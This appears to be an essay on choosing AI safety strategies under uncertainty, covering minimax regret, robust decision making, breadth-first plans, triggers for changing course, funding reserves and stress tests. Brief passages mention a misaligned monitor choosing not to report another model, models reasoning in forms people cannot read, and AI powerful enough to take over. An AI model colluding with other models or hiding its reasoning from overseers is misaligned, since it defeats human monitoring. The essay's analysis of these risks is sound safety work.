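Regret is the difference between what a choice achieves and what the best choice would have achieved in the same future. If a pause is feasible, splitting effort gives 0.45 and the best choice gives 0.6, so the regret from splitting is 0.15. If a pause is not feasible, the regret from splitting is 0.1. The minimax regret rule picks the choice with the smallest maximum regret, which here is splitting, and it doesn't require an estimate of how likely a pause is to be feasible.

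If the community agreed on the probability that a pause is feasible, it could compare the expected chance of success of each option. Splitting effort between alignment research and pursuing a pause is best when that probability is between about 0.29 and 0.57. Alignment research alone is best below that range, and pursuing a pause alone is best above it. Someone who puts the probability at 0.35 and someone who puts it at 0.55 could therefore agree to split effort without settling their disagreement.

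If the chance that a pause is feasible is 0.1, however, putting everything into alignment would give 0.38, while splitting would give only 0.315. The 5–20% estimate for AI 2040's Plan A might therefore favour alignment research if it measured feasibility. But the chance that a pause is feasible may be higher than that estimate, because a feasible pause could still fail to happen if too few people worked for it.

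A more cautious community might judge options only by their worst outcomes. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why this can mislead. If one future is terrible whatever people do, this rule can favor an option that is slightly less bad there, even if it is much worse in every other future. For example, if alignment turned out to be almost impossible, every option might have a 1% to 2% chance of success, and that difference would determine the choice. Regret instead measures how much the choice matters within each future, regardless of how bad that future is overall.

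But minimax regret depends on which options are on the list, including options that nobody chooses. Suppose someone adds a crash programme to put a careful company far ahead of its rivals. Its chance of success is 0.75 if a pause is not feasible but only 0.05 if a pause is feasible. They might instead add a campaign for a total shutdown, with a 0.8 chance of success if a pause is feasible and no chance otherwise.

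| Choice | Largest regret with the original three options | With the crash programme added | With the shutdown campaign added |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on pausing | 0.30 | 0.65 | **0.30** |
| All on alignment | 0.40 | **0.40** | 0.60 |
| Split | **0.15** | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Added option | – | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The rule selects neither new option, but adding either one changes which of the original three it selects. Adding the crash programme leads to putting everything into alignment, while adding the shutdown campaign leads to putting everything into pausing. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) describes this problem as well known. Anderson and Zachary warn that it allows people to manipulate a decision, for example when a public planner is choosing among several firms' projects. In AI safety, supporters of either a pause or alignment research could gain by inventing an extreme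 proposal they didn't expect anyone to adopt.

The recommendation also depends on which futures the table includes. Suppose the original table had a third column for a future in which a pause needs everyone's support. In that future, putting everything into pausing succeeds with probability 0.7, and either other choice succeeds with probability 0.2. The rule would then recommend pausing, even if almost everyone thought that future very unlikely. Anderson and Zachary argue that planners who avoid making up probabilities may instead let an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios decide the result.

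### Looking for the conditions in which a plan fails

Robust decision making relies less on a single rule. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it for decisions under deep uncertainty. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes its aim as better decisions instead of better predictions. Analysts start with a proposed strategy and use a computer model to see how it performs in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They identify the conditions that make it fail, change the strategy to deal with them, and test it again. A robust strategy performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

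In an early example, analysts compared carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology in 1,611 simulated futures. A combination of both policies was robust by two measures.

The split in the pause example does well only if half the community's effort would fairly often achieve a pause when one is feasible. The example puts that chance at 0.45. If it were below one third, the split would never have the highest expected value, however likely it was that a pause is feasible. Someone using minimax regret could still choose the split, because at 0.32 its largest regret would be 0.28, compared with 0.30 for the next best choice.

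A robust analysis would therefore estimate how much support a pause needs. If a pause needs 70% of the community's political effort but few of its researchers, the community could commit that effort and leave most researchers on their current work. Changing the strategy this way may be more useful than arguing about whether the chance of a feasible pause is 0.2 or 0.4.

The method still requires people to build a model and decide which futures are plausible. Climate analysts have decades of data on economies and energy use, whereas people working on AI safety disagree about what a superintelligence could do. A group that is certain alignment is impossible may reject any model in which alignment sometimes succeeds. But the analysis would at least show which disagreements affect the decision.

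*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies similar reasoning to American policy. It recommends that the government prioritize measures that help avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and that leave leaders with as many long-term options as possible. The strategy does not depend on winning the AI race or slowing it down. It would suit people who have little confidence in any forecast, but following it might mean putting too little effort into a treaty that was close to succeeding and needed a concentrated effort.

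### Where concentration is likely to pay

The case for concentrating on one activity is strongest when most of these conditions hold:

- The activity achieves little below a certain size, and the community can reach that size for one such activity but not for several.
- The alternatives are much less promising, or would fail for the same reasons.
- Other people are already paying for the alternatives, or could restart them quickly.
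- No cheap test could show which option is better in the time left.
- The activity does little direct damage to the alternatives.

A campaign for a particular law or treaty comes close to justifying concentrated effort while governments are deciding whether to adopt it. A bill that falls one vote short has no legal force, and politicians may do nothing if ten organisations ask for ten different things. There may also be too little time to try one demand after another. But the campaign mainly needs many groups to make the same request at the same time, which they can do without moving an interpretability researcher to other work or cancelling a grant for theory. Such a campaign could still hurt other plans if outsiders blamed every participant for its failure.

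Preventing the theft of AI models also has a threshold, because a thief needs only one way in. A company that protects its computers but not its staff accounts may spend a lot of money and gain little security. Each company therefore has good reason to concentrate on completing its defences. It can pay for most of this itself, so the wider community doesn't have to give up other work.

A lead plan has the clearest threshold. Four careful companies, each with a quarter of the necessary computing power, might all fall too far behind to matter, while one company with all of it could compete. That was a good reason to concentrate on Anthropic when it was small, but it is a weaker reason to send more safety researchers there now that it competes with OpenAI and has customers and investors to pay for its growth. People also still disagree about whether a lead plan damages pause plans.

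A pause would be a good time to concentrate on safety research as a whole, as in Gan's model. Researchers should still spread their work among methods that fail for different reasons, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium and plutonium.

Most alignment research outside the largest companies meets few of the conditions for concentrating effort. Small teams can make progress on their own, and many of their early experiments are cheap. Very few people do theoretical work on agents, so moving even five of them to a popular plan could end a line of research that would take years to rebuild.

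The devices that would verify a slowdown are the closest match to Nelson's aircraft. Several teams could build cheap prototypes while engineers tried to defeat them. Governments would then need to pay for only one or two designs on a large scale.

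## Ways to commit while keeping alternatives alive

A community that concentrates on one plan can still prepare for that plan being wrong. It might include several approaches in the plan, agree in advance when to change course, or give some of its money to people who reject the plan's assumptions. These arrangements guard against different mistakes, and some require far more resources than others.

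### Several routes in one plan

Michael Dickens argued in June 2026, in *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, that AI companies should publish plans that can survive a false assumption. He calls the usual kind depth-first. Its first step works only under one condition, its second step needs another, and the whole plan fails if either condition is false. His main example is the plan Google DeepMind published in April 2025, which he considers the best from any leading AI company. By his reading, it depends on at least eight conditions:

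1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once stronger abilities appear, there is enough time to develop protections.
3. Somebody can tell which level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities in the models that have them.
5. The AI systems that help with alignment research are aligned, or their misalignment is easy to spot, or people can use them safely anyway.
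6. Google spends enough computing power on alignment research instead of on something more profitable.
7. An AI good enough to solve alignment does not itself threaten human survival.
8. An AI weaker than superintelligence can solve alignment.

Suppose each condition has a 0.9 chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all eight are true is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. If a plan had three routes, each with eight such conditions and none shared, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − (1 − 0.43)³, or about 0.815.

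Real routes usually share some conditions. For example, a company's safety measures and a treaty that restricts only dangerous models both need tests that reveal danger. If s of the eight conditions apply to all three routes, the chance that at least one route works is 0.9ˢ × (1 − (1 − 0.9⁸⁻ˢ)³).

| Conditions shared by all three routes | Chance that at least one works | Upper limit with any number of routes |
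|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.815 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

With four shared conditions, adding routes beyond the first three would raise the chance by less than three percentage points. Finding a route that avoids one of the shared conditions would be more useful. For instance, a treaty that caps computing power would depend less on tests of individual models.

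Links between the conditions within a single route have the opposite effect. For example, people are more likely to have time to develop protections if AI improves gradually. If those two conditions were always true or false together, the single route would have a 0.48 chance of working instead of 0.43.

The calculation also assumes that adding routes doesn't weaken any of them. If splitting people across three routes lowered each condition's chance from 0.9 to 0.8, the chance that at least one of three fully independent routes succeeds would be 0.42, slightly worse than for one well-staffed route. But effort has little influence on some conditions, such as whether a weaker AI can solve alignment at all, and a second route is most valuable when the first depends on one of those.

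One reader questioned what a breadth-first plan could look like if a 16-hour training run might produce a vastly superhuman AI without warning. In that case, most technical approaches would fail together, but an agreement that prevented the training run could still work.

### Google's plan since April 2025

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) state the first condition openly in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the document Dickens criticises. They assume that AI's general abilities will not jump far ahead when computing power and research effort increase gradually, although progress could still be very fast in calendar time. This lets them test their methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes as they go.

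The last four conditions fit the document less well. Dickens writes that the plan requires AI to help solve alignment, but Shah and colleagues describe automated research as a way to speed up the work, not their main aim. They put more weight on helping people judge what an AI produces, for example through debate between two copies of a model. If the plan doesn't need the last four conditions, its chance of success rises from 0.43 to 0.66, almost as much as it would with a second, fully independent route.

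However, Shah and colleagues also leave out governance, which they consider at least as important as the technical work. If other developers don't take similar precautions, someone planning an attack can use a less secure model. Adding the cooperation of other developers as a fifth condition lowers the chance to 0.59. These figures are only illustrations, but they show how much the result depends on who chooses the conditions.

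The plan already includes more than one approach, as Dickens acknowledges. Its first line of defence is to train an aligned model, and its second is to restrict the model's access and monitor what it does, as a company might with an employee who could be a spy. The second could work even if the first failed, but both use AI systems to help detect bad behaviour, and Shah and colleagues warn that a misaligned monitor might choose not to report another model.

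Dickens began his post soon after the plan came out but took a year to finish it, so he was unsure whether the companies' plans had changed. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still recommend the 2025 document as the best account of their team's overall vision, but the team's work has changed. The team used to avoid the immediate priorities of Gemini, Google's main AI model, because they seemed a poor guide to future risks. It now works closely with the Gemini teams, partly because near-future models might themselves drive AI research. Conditions 5 to 8 therefore matter more than they did in 2025.

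The team has also prepared for losing one of its main safeguards. Monitoring a model's written reasoning currently reveals a lot, but future models may reason in a form that people can't read. If that happens, Shah and Farquhar expect to rely more on AI control, for which the team has published a roadmap.

Google has also made changes relevant to conditions 3 and 4. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced safety reviews for large internal uses of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. An update in April 2026 added lower warning levels to catch less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels but finds that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little external accountability.

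The assumption of gradual progress remains. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, told Rob Wiblin in a December 2025 interview that he expected to see problems coming, though he saw some risk at the point when AI systems become powerful enough to take over.

### Ranking alternatives without dropping them

Dickens considers *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* the broadest published plan. In it, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate how much of each major risk would remain.

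| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the American government races to control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
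| Threat of Sabotage: countries hold back each other's AI by threatening to sabotage it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher recommend the first scenario and call the other three reckless, but they list research questions for all four, about 400 in total. For example, they ask how an American national project could recognise that it had become too dangerous to continue. Answers to most of the questions they consider especially important would help in more than one scenario. These include how to monitor computing power and how to keep companies' algorithms secret. A researcher who answers one of these questions loses little if they backed the wrong scenario.

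The ratings measure how dangerous each scenario would be if it happened, not how easy it would be to achieve. Barnett and Scher admit that the first scenario is hard to achieve and isn't a complete strategy. Much of their research on the other three is about how to move from them to a halt, so the agenda is less useful to people who think a global halt is impossible.

Since there isn't enough political will for a halt, Barnett and Scher's immediate request is more modest. They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI projects, without deciding yet whether to use it. People who disagree about a halt could all support this. But it would take years of diplomatic and engineering work, and Barnett and Scher concede that a government might abuse it.

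In his earlier playbook, Holden Karnofsky chose measures that could help on their own, so that success wouldn't depend on a long chain of conditions. He thought even a vague voluntary safety standard could make companies take alignment more seriously. If governments later adopted and enforced the standard, it might slow everyone down even if alignment research was going badly. He found it harder to explain how information security could help as much on its own, since preventing theft doesn't make an AI safe.

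But a playbook offers little guidance on when to abandon a move. Karnofsky's advice to do more of what works is easy to follow only if results arrive early enough to act on.

### Agreeing when to change course

Water engineers have a method for making such decisions in advance. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) starts from the idea that any policy may eventually stop meeting its goals. Planners estimate when each policy would reach that point in different futures (its "sell-by date") and map the policies that could replace it. They then choose a first course of action and take any small steps needed to keep the later options available.

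Planners also choose signposts, which are facts to monitor, and triggers, which are values of those facts that call for a response. Some triggers lead to an adjustment that keeps the plan on track or takes advantage of good news. If an assumption essential to the plan turns out to be false, planners reassess the whole plan.

Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on a simplified version of a real problem, the supply of fresh water from the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake. They estimated that the existing policy would be adequate for about 30 years. Raising the lake's water level substantially might eventually be necessary, but not before about 2080. In the meantime, the government could restrict building around the lake to keep that option open. Groups with different political values preferred different long-term policies, but all could accept using water more efficiently first.

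A community that backs a pause treaty could plan in a similar way. Suppose that at the start of 2027 it puts most of its political effort into a treaty between the United States and China. Its second choice is an American law restricting dangerous training runs, and it wants one or the other in force by the end of 2030. Drafting the law and staffing a campaign for it would take 12 months, and passing it and putting it into effect would take another 18, so the community would have to switch to the law by 30 June 2028.

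If the treaty campaign pays a few lawyers and engineers from the beginning to keep a draft law and monitoring devices ready, it saves the first 12 months of preparation and can continue until 30 June 2029, a year longer than it otherwise could.

The signpost could be whether each country has let the other's inspectors test monitoring equipment in at least one large data centre. Outsiders could check this, and a government would be unlikely to allow the tests unless it was somewhat serious. Petition signatures would be a worse signpost, because campaigners could keep collecting them while the negotiations made no progress.

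| What happens | Prepared response |
|---|---|
| Neither country has allowed a test by 30 June 2029, or only one has | Half of the treaty campaign's budget moves to the law |
| Formal negotiations begin early | Some of the lawyers working on the law help to draft the treaty |
| Developers learn to train dangerous AI on a few ordinary computers | The community reassesses both options, since inspectors could no longer find the training runs |

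Alignment research would continue in every case, because neither a treaty nor a law is enough to make AI safe. The engineers would also keep their jobs after a switch, since an American regulator would need monitoring devices too.

The Dutch case also shows how uncertain such dates are. Newer modelling suggested that the existing water policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. Haasnoot and colleagues add that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell when a policy has failed. They also note that natural variation can hide a change in the climate. AI could change much faster than a lake. If dangerous systems arrived in 2028, a trigger set for 2029 would be useless, so the community would also need an earlier warning sign, such as AI systems taking over most research at the leading companies.

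### Triggers that supporters explain away

A trigger is useful only if people act on it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, originally committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their development outpaced its safety procedures, as quoted by PC Gamer. In February 2026, the company released a new version (Anthropic, 2026), which Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the most significant update so far. The new version removed the commitment to pause, and according to Firstpost, the company cited greater competition and a lack of effective regulation.

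Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little while its competitors continued, but its original commitment would have been more credible if it had planned for competition, which was an obvious possibility in 2023. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, reports that Karnofsky argued for the change. He was not at the company when it made the commitments, and now thinks that making such specific ones was a mistake. He prefers aspirational goals, which are easier to keep when circumstances change, but also easier to interpret as having been met.

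Haasnoot and colleagues' method allows planners to reassess a plan when one of its assumptions fails, so some rule changes are justified. Outsiders can more easily tell these from excuses if planners write down in advance which discoveries would justify a change. It also helps if someone else decides whether those discoveries have been made. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for external review of the company's risk reports. A reviewer can make a danger harder to deny, but has less influence if the company can rewrite the rule afterwards.

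In the treaty example, donors could reduce this problem by signing conditional grants. Half of their money would go automatically to the law campaign after June 2029 unless an independent judge confirmed that both inspections had taken place. This would make the switch more believable, but the treaty campaign might struggle to hire people whose jobs could end on a known date, and a government that disliked the treaty could delay until the money moved. The judge could also force a bad switch if an unrelated trade dispute had postponed an inspection by a month. One short extension, which only the judge could grant, would deal with some of these cases.

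### Reserving money for unpopular approaches

Preparing to switch plans protects only the alternatives that planners have thought of. Reserving money for unpopular approaches can protect others, and it need not be expensive. Twenty teams of ten researchers, at an assumed $300,000 per person, would cost $60 million a year, about 3% of what the main AI safety funders expected to give in 2026.

People who favour a mainstream approach can still support such a reserve. Shah and colleagues concentrate on methods that fit into current AI development, but think slower research is also worth investing in, such as agent foundations and formal methods, which aim to prove mathematically that a system behaves as intended. Google's team still does some theoretical work on agents, though most of its effort has moved closer to its products.

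The size of each team matters because an approach may have to grow quickly if the main plan fails. Suppose each researcher can train two newcomers a year, who can then do the same. In two years, a team of ten could grow to 90, but a single researcher's group could reach only nine. If a donor funds one person for a year, the community will have little to switch to, even though the donor may be able to claim to support an alternative. Twenty teams may also be too many if there are only enough experienced people to lead eight.

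To keep the plan's supporters from controlling the reserve, donors could give separate budgets to several people who reject the plan's assumptions and let each make grants without the others' approval. These grantmakers could look for approaches whose weaknesses differ from the main plan's, as Dung and Mai recommend for alignment techniques. Many of the projects would still fail. The plan's supporters would be tempted to cancel the reserve whenever money was short, but multi-year grants would make that harder.

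A reserve can't undo direct damage, however, such as a treaty campaign that makes officials distrust everyone who works on AI safety.

### Paying people to attack the plan

Paying people to criticise a plan costs even less. Shah and colleagues describe one way to organise this, an alignment stress test, in which a team tries to show that one assumption behind an alignment plan is false. For tests of protections against misuse, they recommend keeping the attackers separate from the people who built the protections, so that the two groups don't overlook the same weaknesses. They also give the attackers advantages, such as full knowledge of the protections, because a real attacker might try much harder than they do.

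Supporters of a treaty could pay engineers to try to hide a data centre from inspectors in an exercise, and pay former diplomats to look for loopholes in the treaty's text. The results could also trigger funding decisions. For example, if the engineers hid the data centre in two exercises out of three, funders would stop paying for that inspection system until someone fixed it.

The critics need an employer who can accept bad news. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and closer to its lobbying staff. Some people inside the company worried that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Treaty campaigners who hired their own critics would face a similar problem, since a damaging report could hurt their fundraising.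 A donor who also funds the reserve would be a better employer, because learning about a flaw in the treaty would help that donor decide which alternatives to expand.
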